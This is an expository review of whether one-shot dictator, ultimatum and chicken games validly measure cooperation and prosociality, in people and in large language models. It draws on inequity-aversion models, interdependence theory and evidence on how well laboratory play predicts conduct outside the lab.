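# Do one-shot economic games measure cooperation and prosociality in AI systems?

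## The three games and what a valid measure would have to show

One-shot economic games are short experiments in which a player makes one decision that affects their own earnings and someone else's. Psychologists used such games to study trust in the 1950s, and economists later made them a standard laboratory tool for measuring generosity, fairness and cooperation in people. In the past few years, researchers have given the same games to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly for practical reasons. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) describes models that already negotiate contracts, buy supplies and settle disputes for the people who deploy them, so it matters how such a model treats the other side. It is less clear whether the model's score in a ten-dollar game is any guide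 to that treatment.

### Rules, predictions and typical play

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. A dictator who cares only about money gives nothing, but most people give something. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled more than a hundred experiments and found that the average gift was about 28% of the sum. *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021) reports that roughly a third of dictators keep everything, a third give some but less than half, and a third give half or more. Gifts are much smaller, though not zero, when dictators have to work for the money first.

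The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers a division of a sum of money, and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The standard prediction is that a responder who wants only money will accept any positive amount, so a proposer who foresees this will offer the smallest unit available, such as one dollar out of ten. Real proposers offer far more. In a 2004 meta-analysis of 37 papers, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen found an average offer of 40%, with responders rejecting 16% of offers. Thielmann and colleagues report that responders hardly ever reject offers of 40% or more and almost always reject offers below 10%. Because low offers are likely to be rejected, a substantial offer is also prudent, which is probably why proposers offer more than dictators give.

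Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and each can swerve or keep going. A driver does best by keeping going while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, both get the worst outcome. *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly* (Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2013) describes a milder version, the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each can get out and shovel or stay in the warm car, and if one shovels, both get home. Experimenters count swerving or shovelling as the cooperative choice.

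Self-interest doesn't predict a single move in chicken. Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013) explain in *The psychology of social dilemmas* that the best move depends on what a player expects of the other, since it pays to go straight only if the other player will swerve. Human play also varies, so there is no single human rate of cooperation, or swerving, to compare a model with. In *Loss avoidance during social interactions*, Kuper-Smith and Korn (2025) had 603 people in the United Kingdom play one-shot chicken with hypothetical payoffs. They created different versions by subtracting a constant from every payoff, which changes which outcomes are losses but not how the outcomes rank. When swerving ruled out any loss, 91% of players swerved. When going straight was the only way to avoid a loss, 49% swerved, and in the remaining versions 76% did.

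"One-shot" means that the players meet once, with no later round in which to reward or punish each other. This removes a large confound, because in repeated play people can be kind in order to gain later. Much of what they do is also a response to the other player's last move. In Kuper-Smith and Korn's repeated experiments, which used a different game, 79% of all decisions matched the other player's previous move. The one-shot format still leaves some selfish reasons for decency, since the ultimatum responder can punish a mean offer immediately. Only the dictator game gives the other player no way to respond, which is why Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, describe it as a game that researchers regard as a pure measure of prosociality.

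All the predictions above assume that players want only money for themselves. Game theory does not require this; a player who values a stranger's earnings and acts accordingly is rational. A player who departs from the predictions therefore either cares about something besides their own payout or has made a mistake, as Thielmann and colleagues point out, and the choice alone does not show which.

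### How a language model takes the test

To have a language model play one of these games, the experimenter sends it the rules as text, and the model replies with a number or the name of an option. For example, a prompt for the dictator game might read, "You hold $10. Pass as many whole dollars as you like to a stranger and keep the rest. Reply with one number." The model might reply "5". Usually the stranger does not exist and nobody receives any money.

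One such answer is weak evidence, because models normally choose their words partly at random and the next query may return a 3. Researchers therefore repeat the query many times, often with small changes that should not matter. *Sparks of Rationality*, a 2026 study of how models' choices compare with people's, used eleven pots from $5 to $15, with several equivalent wordings for each, and allowed only whole-dollar answers. For games with two options, Affonso labels the options with arbitrary letters and shuffles them, so that a model cannot pick an option because its name sounds better.

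Researchers then average the results. They call the mean share given away the model's "generosity" or "altruism", and the percentage of cooperative choices its "cooperation rate". For example, in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the dictator game to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose internal workings researchers can inspect, and report an average gift of 46.4%. Researchers often compare such averages with human ones. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) does this for ultimatum offers and finds that one model in twelve matches the human mean of 40%.

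These comparisons are less exact than they look because the human average covers many people, while the model's covers many answers from one system. The spread in human answers reflects differences between people, whereas the spread in the model's answers mostly reflects chance in the choice of words. A model that gave exactly $3 out of $10 every time would come close to the human mean in the dictator game but would resemble no known human population. A good deal of the evidence on "cooperation" in models also comes from repeated rather than one-shot games. Affonso's games mostly run for five to twenty rounds, and each prompt includes the history of earlier rounds, so the cooperation rate mixes the model's opening move with its later reactions.

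### Acts, dispositions and cooperation

Calling an average gift "generosity" requires a further inference, from what a player did to what the player is like. A prosocial act benefits someone else, whatever the motive, so giving a stranger five dollars qualifies even if the giver only wanted to look good. Prosociality is the lasting disposition to act this way with different people and in different situations. A single transfer is some evidence of that disposition, but several motives can produce the same transfer. Players may offer half in the ultimatum game because they prefer equal shares or because they fear a refusal.

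Cooperation means choosing the option that serves the players jointly when each is tempted by another option. It need not involve concern for the other player. In chicken, a driver who is convinced that the oncoming car will not turn may swerve to stay alive, and the experimenter records this as cooperation. The swerve also meets the definition of a prosocial act given above, since the other driver survives too, but it is not generous. In the dictator game, a generous gift is not cooperation, because the sum is fixed and the gift only moves money from one player to the other.

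In *Social Preferences and Cooperation in Simple Social Dilemma Games*, Cox, Karam and Murphy had people play one-shot dilemmas with and without a human counterpart. If people cooperate mainly out of concern for the other player, cooperation should fall sharply when there is no other player to benefit. It fell only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experimenters concluded that concern for others is not the main driver of cooperation in these games. The result does not prove that there was no difference, and the study does not appear to have included chicken. Still, it is a reason not to treat a cooperation rate as a measure of kindness in people or models.

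### Four tests of a test

Psychologists have a vocabulary for the gap between a score and the trait it is supposed to measure.

*Reliability* is whether a test gives the same result when someone repeats it under the same conditions. A model that gives away 46% on average on Monday should give away about 46% on Tuesday if the prompt and model version are the same. Reliability is easy to check, but it is also easy to overrate. A model that returns "5" every time is perfectly reliable, but it might do so only because its training text is full of even splits.

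*Construct validity* is whether a test measures the trait it is said to measure. In the dictator game, a player may give half because they know it is the expected answer, not because they care about the recipient. Niszczota and Antoniou set out an account on which people share because departing from the norm of an equal split causes psychological discomfort, which grows steeply with the size of the departure. On that account, a dictator could give to avoid this discomfort without any concern for the recipient's welfare.

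Thielmann and colleagues offer the best defence of the games on this point. They argue that a choice in a game expresses a preference, which is what the games are meant to study, however it came about, whereas a questionnaire about kindness collects claims. When the games use real money, people who want to appear kinder than they are have to pay to do so. This is a good argument that the games measure a preference on one occasion with something at stake, but it does not show that they measure a lasting disposition. It also relies on a cost that a language model does not obviously bear.

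*Convergent validity* is whether different tests of the same trait agree. People who give more as dictators should also score as more prosocial on other measures, and to a fair extent they do. Thielmann and colleagues report consistent, medium-sized associations between dictator giving and traits such as honesty-humility, which covers fairness and a reluctance to exploit others. The associations are considerably weaker for ultimatum offers, as one would expect if people make those offers partly to avoid rejection. *Greater effects of mutual cooperation and defection on subsequent cooperation*, a 2020 paper on reciprocity, also cites several studies in which people's cooperation in one game correlated with their cooperation in others, which the researchers took as a sign of general prosociality. These findings support using the games on people, but they don't automatically apply to language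 models, whose answers may correlate in other ways or not at all.

A score has *predictive validity* if it forecasts behaviour outside the test. For example, a model might give away half the money in the dictator game, then work as a purchasing agent and notice that a supplier has undercharged by mistake. If the game score has predictive validity, models that give more should be more likely to point out the error. This property matters most to anyone choosing a model, and a game could do well on the other three without having it. A model might, for instance, answer consistently across similar games because it recognises the type of game.

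### What "outside the test" means for a model

For a language model, the equivalent of a person's everyday conduct outside the test is its conduct in a deployment context, the conditions under which someone puts it to work. These usually include a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user request and that often assigns it a role, such as negotiator or tutor. The model may have tools for sending messages, running code or making payments. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation it works for, and may deal with other agents, human or artificial, who have their own principals. The ten-dollar prompt specifies almost none of these conditions.

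There is some evidence that the blanks matter. Zhang and colleagues compared prompts for the dictator game that differed in a single word of the role description. The model gave 49.1% on average when told to be a generous decision-maker and 22.1% when told to be a selfish one. This large difference is unsurprising, since a model that follows instructions should give less when told to be selfish, but it shows that the 46.4% given under the neutral prompt depends on the prompt as well as the model. An operator's instruction to "secure the best price for our company" doesn't explicitly ask for selfishness, but it may well change how much the model gives too.

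The standard of good conduct may also change when a model acts for somebody. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate how socially appropriate every whole-pound split of £10 was. Half read that a person had made the split, and half that a person had delegated it to a language model. Participants judged the model's splits less appropriate on the whole, although the most common response did not change. If people hold a delegate to a somewhat different standard, average human giving may be the wrong target for a model that is spending someone else's money.

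A score also applies only to the model version tested. Affonso's cooperation rates for OpenAI's smaller models, mostly from repeated games, ranged from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, so a company that upgrades its model cannot assume that the old version's score still holds.

Defenders of the games can answer that people also behave differently at work, at home and in the laboratory, yet their traits still show up in how they play. Economic games are meant to strip a situation down to its critical features, and a bare prompt lets researchers put the same question to every model. To find out whether the results carry over to other settings, researchers would need to score a range of models on the bare game, give the same models a system prompt, tools and a principal, and check whether the models that gave more in the first setting also treat others better in the second.

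## What a choice in each game can reveal: the theory

A result from one setting carries over to another only if the two share the features that affect behaviour. Interdependence theory is an attempt to describe those features. The psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley introduced it in 1959 and based it largely on the analysis of games. Interdependence is the pattern of control that people have over their own and each other's outcomes, such as money, reputation or feelings.

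### Where the three games stand

Columbus and Molho (2021), in *Subjective Interdependence and Prosocial Behaviour*, describe situations along three dimensions. Mutual dependence is how much each person controls the other's outcomes. Conflict of interests is how much one person's gain is the other's loss. Relative power is how much more control one person has than the other over both people's outcomes. Earlier versions of the theory had further dimensions, such as how much coordination a situation requires, but Columbus and Molho leave out coordination because people do not seem to perceive situations that way. They treat missing information and the prospect of meeting again as forms of uncertainty, which can affect all three dimensions.

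In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides alone how to split a fixed sum of money with a recipient, so every dollar one player gets is a dollar less for the other.

In the ultimatum game, both players have power because the proposer sets the terms and the responder can veto them. Their interests conflict over the division, but they have a shared interest in avoiding a rejection.

The two players in Chicken have equal power because they have the same options and payoffs. Each player's result depends on what both do. Both want to avoid a crash, but each wants the other to yield.

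These differences determine which traits a player's choice can reveal. Selfish and considerate players behave alike when a game gives them no chance to exploit anyone. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet argue in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (2020) that a player can exploit another most freely when power and conflict of interests are high and no retaliation will follow. Restraint is clear evidence of concern for the other person only under those conditions. The dictator is in exactly that position and the ultimatum proposer is only partly in it, while a chicken player who tries to exploit the other risks a crash.

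### From the stated payoffs to the player's reasons

Interdependence theorists call the payoffs that an experimenter announces the "given situation". A player reconsiders those payoffs in light of other concerns and responds to the result, called the "effective situation". Van Lange and colleagues describe this step as putting weights on one's own outcome, the other person's outcome and equality between the two.

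Thielmann and colleagues list six motives that can guide a player's choice. A player may want the most for themselves (greed), the most for the other player (altruism), the largest total (social welfare), the smallest gap (fairness), the largest lead (competitiveness) or the least for the other player (spite). In a ten-dollar dictator game, a dictator motivated by greed, competitiveness or spite gives nothing. One motivated by fairness gives five dollars, and one motivated by altruism gives all ten. Social welfare doesn't favor any particular gift, because the total is ten dollars however the dictator divides it.

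Predicting a choice from a motive is therefore fairly easy. Researchers who treat a game score as a sign of prosociality have to infer the motive from the choice, which is much harder.

### The dictator game: what an even split leaves open

In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for players who dislike unequal outcomes. For a player who is ahead of the other, it reduces to:

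utility = own payoff − *b* × (own payoff − other's payoff)

The number *b*, which is at least 0 and less than 1, measures how much the player minds being ahead. A dictator who gives away *g* dollars out of ten keeps 10 − *g* and is ahead by 10 − 2*g*. Each extra dollar given costs the dictator one dollar but narrows the gap by two, so it changes the dictator's utility by 2*b* − 1. If *b* is below 0.5, giving lowers utility, so the dictator gives nothing. If *b* is above 0.5, giving raises utility until both players have five dollars, so the dictator gives five. No such player gives more than half, because that would cost more money and leave the dictator behind.

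For example, a dictator with a *b* of 0.3 gets a utility of 7 from keeping everything and 5 from an even split. With a *b* of 0.6, keeping everything gives a utility of 4, and the even split still gives 5.

Under this formula, the game separates players into two groups but does not reveal differences within each group. A dictator with a *b* of 0.45 minds inequality a good deal but gives exactly as much as one who doesn't mind it at all. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that real dictators do not divide so neatly, and cite an experiment in which about 60% gave something but less than half. They suggest letting the discomfort of being ahead grow more than proportionally with the gap, so that a dictator may stop giving at two or three dollars. A researcher can then learn more from intermediate gifts, but only if they know how the discomfort grows with the gap.

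The number *b* describes a pattern of choices, and Fehr and Schmidt state that their model does not explain why it is positive. The formula therefore assigns a *b* above 0.5 to a dictator who gives half, whether the dictator is strongly concerned for the recipient or is only repeating a norm.

Some evidence suggests that the distinction is real in people. In *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) told responders the average offer before they accepted or rejected their own, which raised both the offers and the likelihood of rejection. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concluded that this pattern fits a dislike of departures from a norm of equity, but not theories in which people dislike the income gap itself. The experiment shows that the right test can distinguish a dislike of inequality from an attachment to a norm, but because it used the ultimatum game, it doesn't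 show why dictators give.

Thielmann and colleagues describe one such test for dictators, in which whatever they give is tripled before it reaches the recipient. Giving $2.50 now makes the payoffs equal, at $7.50 each. A player who minds inequality enough gives that amount. (Each dollar given now narrows the gap by $4, so a *b* above 0.25 is enough.) A player who wants the largest total gives all $10, which becomes $30. A player who gives half of any sum out of habit gives $5 and keeps $5, while the recipient gets $15. In the standard game, the first and third players would both give $5 if the first player's *b* was above 0.5, so their choices would not tell them apart.

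### The ultimatum game: generosity or prudence

Suppose a proposer has 100 points to divide, cares only about their own points and chooses among four offers. The acceptance chances below are invented for illustration.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Points kept if accepted | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 90 | 18 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 70 | 49 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 60 | 57 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 50 | 50 |

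The selfish proposer offers 40, which is also the average human offer. Small changes in what proposers believe about responders can change their best offer, so equally selfish proposers can look more or less generous. A selfish proposer who thinks an offer of 30 has a 90% chance of acceptance expects 63 points from it and offers 30. One who thinks responders accept 40 only 80% of the time expects 48 points from that offer and does better by offering an even split.

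A proposer who minds being ahead can also be indistinguishable from a purely selfish one. With a *b* of 0.3, offering 40 gives this proposer an expected utility of 51.3 and offering half gives 50, so both proposers offer 40.

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a second number, *a*, measures how much a player minds being behind. A responder who accepts a share *s* of the pot gets a utility of *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*), and one who rejects it gets zero. The responder therefore rejects any share below *a*/(1 + 2*a*). If *a* is one third, the cut-off is 20% of the pot, and if *a* is 0.75, it is 30%. A proposer who knows the cut-off and whose *b* is below 0.5 offers exactly that share. The size of the offer then reflects the responder's dislike of being behind and is weak evidence of the proposer's kindness.

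Responders' choices are no easier to interpret. A responder may accept a low offer because they want the money or because they want the proposer to earn something. They may reject it out of spite or because they prefer equality, since rejection leaves both players with nothing.

Researchers use the dictator game to separate these explanations because it removes the veto and leaves the rest of the task almost unchanged. If proposers offered large shares purely out of fairness, they should give just as much when the other player cannot refuse. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) ran both games with and without pay in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*. With pay, the results of the two games differed significantly, and doubling the sum did not change this. The researchers concluded that fairness alone cannot explain what proposers do.

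Comparing the same player's choices in the dictator and ultimatum games is much more informative than comparing averages, and Thielmann and colleagues recommend it. A player who keeps everything as a dictator but offers more when the other player has more power is probably acting out of greed. Averages can mislead. If people give 28% on average as dictators and offer 40% as proposers, 28 points might be generosity and the other 12 strategy, but a gap of 12 points between averages may not describe any individual. Suppose seven of ten players give half in both games, while the other three give nothing as dictators and offer 40% as proposers. The average gap is 12 points, although no player has a gap of 12.

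They also describe a way to vary the strength of the veto. When the responder rejects an offer, both players receive a set fraction of what they would have got. A fraction of 0 gives the ordinary ultimatum game, and a fraction of 1 gives the veto no effect, as in the dictator game. With a fraction of one half and the acceptance chances in the table, the selfish proposer's best offer falls from 40 to 30, which earns an average of 59.5 points, though real responders might change their behaviour too. A proposer who gives half out of firm concern for equality would still offer half.

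Even this comparison fails to detect some players' concern for the other player. The proposer with a *b* of 0.3 offers 40 in the ultimatum game and gives nothing as a dictator, exactly as a player with no such concern would. The gap between the two games can reveal strategic giving, but it cannot show that a player who gives nothing as a dictator is indifferent to the other player.

Competition can hide even a strong concern for fairness. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment in which nine proposers competed to split a sum of money with one responder, who could accept only the highest offer. In all four countries where it was run, the responder was getting almost the whole sum within five or six rounds. In their model, this happens however much the proposers dislike inequality. No single proposer can make the result equal by bidding less, because someone else will win with a higher bid.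 Someone who saw only the bids might conclude that none of the proposers cared about fairness.

### Chicken: selfish yielding and prosocial defiance

The following payoffs define a simple version of chicken. Each cell lists the player's own payoff first and the other player's second.

| | Other yields | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player yields** | 5, 5 | 3, 10 |
| **Player goes straight** | 10, 3 | 2, 2 |

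Let *q* be the probability the player assigns to the other yielding. Yielding gives the player an average payoff of 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + 2*q*, and going straight gives 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 8*q*. Yielding therefore has the higher average payoff when *q* is below 1/6. A selfish player who expects the other to go straight will yield to get 3 instead of 2.

A player who wants the largest joint total would compare the average total from each choice. If this player yields, the total is 10 when the other player also yields and 13 when the other goes straight, which averages 13 − 3*q*. If this player goes straight, the total is 13 when the other yields and 4 when neither does, which averages 4 + 9*q*. Yielding is better when *q* is below 3/4. Above that, going straight is better because the other player is likely to yield, and the total is lower when both yield than when only one does.

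The same arithmetic works for the other motives. An altruist always yields, because yielding benefits the other player whichever move that player makes, while a competitive player never yields. A player who wants the smallest gap between the two payoffs tries to match the other's move, and so yields when *q* is above one half.

| What the player wants | The player yields when the other's chance of yielding is |
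|---|---|
| The most for themselves | below 1/6 |
| The largest joint total | below 3/4 |
| The most for the other | anything |
| The smallest gap | above 1/2 |
| The largest lead | never |

At a *q* of 0.1, the selfish player yields and the fair-minded player goes straight. At 0.9, the fair-minded player yields, while the selfish player and the player who cares about the total both go straight. A researcher who counts yields as cooperation would score these players quite differently depending on what the players expected.

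Going straight serves both players only under some payoffs. If both players got 7 for yielding together, the total would be 14, more than any other combination offers, and a player who cared about the total would always yield. Researchers can remove the ambiguity by choosing payoffs like these, but selfish players will still have a reason to yield, because chicken is by definition a game in which a crash is worse than giving way.

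This also means that the baseline yielding rate for a selfish population is above zero and depends on the payoffs. In the game above, purely selfish players who cannot coordinate are in equilibrium when each yields one time in six. If each lost 20 points in a crash instead of receiving 2, they would yield 23 times in 28, and the "cooperation rate" would rise from about 17% to 82% without anyone caring more about anyone else. Researchers need to compare a language model's yielding rate with this selfish baseline before treating it as a sign of goodwill.

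### What a researcher has to add

Thielmann and colleagues defend economic games as a way to observe preferences, but they accept that a single game rarely identifies the process behind a choice. The examples suggest that it would also help to know what the player expects, how much control the player thinks each side has, and how the same player behaves in other games.

Expectations matter most in the ultimatum game and chicken. Castillo, Cross and Freer, drawing on work by Charles Manski, note that choices alone cannot separate a player's decision rule from the player's beliefs. Economists often deal with this by assuming that players' beliefs are accurate. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* objects that this assumes participants already know what kinds of player there are, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. Without the assumption, choices in simple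 bargaining games still limit how common each type of player can be, but they no longer fix the exact shares.

A more direct solution is to ask players what they expect others to do. In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) combined the choices of a large Dutch sample in the ultimatum game with the proposers' estimates of how responders would react. A model that used these stated beliefs predicted behaviour much better than one that assumed accurate beliefs, including behaviour not used to fit the model. In chicken, a stated belief can rule out some motives. A player who yields may be maximising their own payoff if they put the other's chance of yielding at one in ten, but not if they put it at one half.

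Language models are easy to ask, but their answers are less conclusive, because a model can state a probability without having used it to choose its move. The calculations also assume that the payoffs matter to the player, which would have to be established separately for a model.

Perceived control matters because players respond to the situation as they understand it. Molho and Balliet, in *Navigating Interdependent Social Situations* (2017), point out that people in everyday life rarely know exactly how their choices affect each other and have to infer it from experience and cues. Even when an experimenter states the payoffs, a dictator who suspects that the recipient will find out their name may still feel dependent on the recipient's goodwill. A gift made for that reason would be strategic, even though the written rules leave no room for strategy. Researchers can check for this with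 a short questionnaire that Columbus and Molho describe, which asks, among other things, whether each person's actions affect the other and who has more power over their own outcome. These perceptions correlate with how prosocially people behave.

Having someone play several games helps identify their motives when the games differ in one motive at a time. In the generosity game, the dictator's own payment is fixed, and the dictator decides only how much the recipient gets. Thielmann and colleagues reason that someone who gives the recipient the maximum in this game but keeps everything in the dictator game kept the money out of greed, not spite or competitiveness.

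Another pair of games starts with the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always pays the individual more but mutual cooperation pays both players more than mutual defection. The second game adds an option to withdraw for a fixed, middling payment. A player who defects in the first game but withdraws in the second probably defected for fear of being exploited, while one who defects in both probably wanted to gain more.

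This method works only if players have the same motives in each game, and the human evidence for that is mixed. According to Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet's review, people's choices correlate at about 0.7 to 0.8 when they repeat the same game and at about 0.4 between different games. Part of this drop is expected because different games allow different traits to affect choices. But motives may also shift from one decision to the next. *A Choice Prediction Competition for Social Preferences in Simple Extensive Form Games* compared several simple models of how people play two-person games with randomly selected payoffs. In the best model, each choice follows one of several rules, including rational self-interest, maximising the joint payoff and increasing fairness.

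Fehr and Schmidt proposed testing this for a given player by estimating *a* and *b* from that player's choices in one game and checking whether the same values predict the player's choices in the others.

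## Human experiments: perceived control, changed rules and conduct outside the laboratory

Fehr and Schmidt's test would work only if players see each game as the experimenter defined it. Psychologists have examined this by asking people how they see the situations they are in and comparing their answers with what they do.

### How people read a situation

Their main tool is the Situational Interdependence Scale, which Gerpott and colleagues developed in 2018. Columbus and Molho describe its short form, which has six items, two for each dimension of interdependence. For conflict of interests, people rate statements such as "We can both obtain our preferred outcomes." Ratings on the three dimensions vary largely independently, so someone can see a sharp conflict in a situation without seeing either side as stronger.

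Across several studies, these perceptions explained about 25% to 50% of the variance in behaviour between economic games, such as higher cooperation in one dilemma than in another. This estimate does not apply to differences between people, such as why one person is more generous than another.

Perceived conflict and power in the games also vary with the real payoffs, so the payoffs could explain part of this relationship. To separate the effect of perceptions from that of payoffs, Columbus and colleagues changed perceptions directly. Describing a game as a "Stock Market" game instead of a "Community" game can change how much conflict of interests people see in it. Columbus and Molho conclude from this work that the link between perceived conflict and prosocial behaviour is at least partly causal, but they warn that researchers have tried only a few labels.

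A label effect makes it hard to treat a single score as a fixed property of the player, since two laboratories could get different scores from the same person by naming the game differently. The best reply is that the name changes what players expect of each other. People who hear "Stock Market" may reasonably expect the other player to act selfishly, and respond to that expectation without caring any less about others. This defence is plausible for chicken but weaker for the dictator game, where the recipient makes no move.

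Gerpott and colleagues found that stable traits also influence how much dependence and conflict people see in everyday situations, though the correlations with broad personality traits were below 0.20. Inexperienced negotiators often overestimate the conflict between the two sides at first, then correct themselves by asking questions or seeing the results. A one-shot game gives players no chance to do this, so a stingy offer may come from a misreading that the same person would soon have corrected.

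Columbus and colleagues used experience sampling, in which people repeatedly report on situations from their daily lives, to test whether perceptions matter outside games. Participants described encounters with friends, colleagues, strangers or a romantic partner. The more conflict of interests they saw, the less prosocially they said they had behaved, a small to medium-sized association. They reported behaving more prosocially when they saw more mutual dependence, but this association was smaller. Power by itself was not associated with prosocial behaviour, but the association with conflict was stronger when the participant held more of the power. In another experience-sampling study, conflict mattered less when people trusted the person they were dealing with.

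These are self-reports, and the order of events is uncertain. Someone who has just refused a favour may describe the situation as a conflict to justify the refusal. But if the pattern is right, the dictator game combines the two conditions under which people help least, so a dictator who gives nothing might still be quite helpful when interests partly coincide. Columbus and Molho also report that prosocial behaviour raises trust more when it happens despite a perceived conflict.

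### Small changes to the rules

In the usual dictator game, the most selfish choice is to give nothing. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), the economist John List also let dictators take money from the other player. People gave less when they had this option. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, cite this result and a similar one by Bardsley among the evidence that the dictator game is sensitive to context.

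The result is a problem for the idea that a gift reveals how much a player values the other's earnings. A dictator who gives $2 when the least they can give is $0 evidently prefers giving $2 to giving nothing. If only the final payoffs matter to them, adding an option to take $1 cannot reverse that preference. They might take the dollar if they like that best, but they have no reason to switch to giving nothing. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula they would not even take the dollar, because taking moves them further from the division they prefer. When adding the option to take money leads givers to give nothing, something besides the payoffs must be affecting them.

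A likely explanation is that people judge what is decent by comparing the options they have. If the least generous option is to give nothing, a player can avoid looking selfish by giving a little. When players can also take money, leaving the other player's money alone may already seem decent.

The average gift therefore depends on the rules, and "people give 28%" describes behavior under one set of them. The game can still be useful. Concern about looking mean is a real motive that also affects how people behave elsewhere, and a rule change that lowers everyone's gifts could still leave players in the same order from most to least generous.

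In Wang and Navarro-Martinez's own experiments, average giving varied with who received the money and whether participants had earned it. Students with €5 gave another student €1.38 on average, or 28%, and 25% of them gave nothing. The same students gave a medical charity €2.24, or 45%, and 15% gave nothing. A separate group, who first had to earn the €5 by typing in strings of characters, gave the charity €1.34 on average, and 47% gave nothing.

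### What the games share with personality tests

If play reflects a lasting disposition, it should correlate with personality traits. The largest test of this is a meta-analysis by Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, which pooled 3,523 results from 770 studies. It covered 51 traits and six games, including the dictator and ultimatum games. The average correlation between a trait and prosocial behaviour ranged from −0.18 to 0.26.

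A correlation of 0 means two measures have no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means they have a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so even the trait with the strongest link accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how people play.

A sceptic could stop there, but the pattern of the correlations is more encouraging than their size. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet worked out in advance which traits each game should bring out, based on what they call affordances, the opportunities a situation offers for a trait to show itself. They list four:

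- a chance to exploit someone
- a chance to reciprocate
- a conflict between short-term and long-term interests
- dependence on others under uncertainty

Most of the traits that correlated with play were conceptually linked to one of these, especially the chance to exploit. For several traits, the correlations also varied between games as predicted. This would be hard to explain if the games measured only noise.

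The meta-analysis therefore suggests that behaviour in games reflects personality, and that each game reflects the traits it gives people a chance to express. A dictator's gift is some evidence of how the dictator treats people who cannot retaliate, but weaker evidence of how the dictator returns favours, because the game offers none to return. The theory suggests that perceptions of conflict and power should affect how well personality predicts behaviour, but in a study that Columbus and Molho describe, personality predicted behaviour about equally well whatever conflict and power people perceived.

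All these correlations compare game scores with scores on other tests, usually questionnaires. They are evidence about convergent validity, but they don't show whether a game score predicts what people do when no one is testing them.

### Does play predict conduct?

The economists Steven Levitt and John List raised this problem in 2007, in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* They gave six reasons for caution:

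- Participants act under the experimenter's eye.
- Their decisions are unlikely to remain anonymous.
- Context matters, and experimenters cannot fully control it.
- The stakes differ from those in real life.
- The people who take part differ from those who make most real decisions.
- Experiments restrict the available choices and the time horizon.

List's taking game is an example of the last point. These points are reasons laboratory results might not carry over to conduct outside the laboratory. Researchers need to observe the same people inside and outside the laboratory to learn whether the results do carry over.

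Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, compared behaviour in games with behaviour outside the laboratory more systematically than anyone had before. Earlier studies typically compared one game with one behaviour, and the results were mixed. Journals tend to prefer positive results, so studies that found a link were probably over-represented.

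The researchers recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students of the University of London, to visit a laboratory on three days in the same week. On the first day, participants said how often they had done each of 20 kind acts, such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven one-shot games, one of which, chosen at random, determined their pay. They played the dictator game twice, once as the dictator, and the ultimatum game twice. They also played two trust games, in which one player sends money that triples on the way and the other decides how much to return. The last game was a public goods game, in which four players pay into a fund that doubles and is then shared equally.

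On the third day, participants did an unrelated task and collected £30 in notes and small change. They left one at a time, about three minutes apart, and each met a research assistant outside, who made one of five requests.

| Request | People who faced it | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Help carry two large but light boxes to the basement | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
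| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

Participants played the games much as people do in other studies. In the dictator game, 37% gave nothing and 25% gave half. Participants were also fairly consistent, as two-thirds of the correlations between their different decisions in the games were statistically significant.

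To test whether game decisions were related to conduct outside the laboratory, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez calculated 48 correlations, pairing eight game decisions with the five requests and with a combined measure of the three donations. Only one was significant, a correlation of 0.54 between sending money in the trust game and giving to the children's charity. In 48 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or three significant results on average. Some correlations were positive and others negative, with no clear pattern. Three of the eight game decisions, including the dictator's gift, were significantly related to the self-reports from the first day, but none of those correlations was above 0.2.

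This null result is good evidence against a strong link between these games and these acts, but it cannot rule out a weak one. Each participant faced only one request, so the groups were small. In a group of 50, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and a true correlation of 0.14 would do so only about one time in six. Some game decisions came from only half the participants, which made those samples even smaller. Only six people refused the box request, so it could show little about differences between participants. The game decisions were also noisy. Everyone responded to a fixed ultimatum offer of £5 out of £10, and roughly 14% rejected it. Rejecting an even split costs both players £5 and corrects no unfairness, so some participants were probably confused or careless.

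The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), pools earlier studies in a meta-analysis. According to Wang and Navarro-Martinez, it found that 39.7% of the reported correlations between games and field behaviour were significant, and that the average correlation was 0.14. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020) report in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?* that the average was 0.27 in the papers that reported significant correlations.

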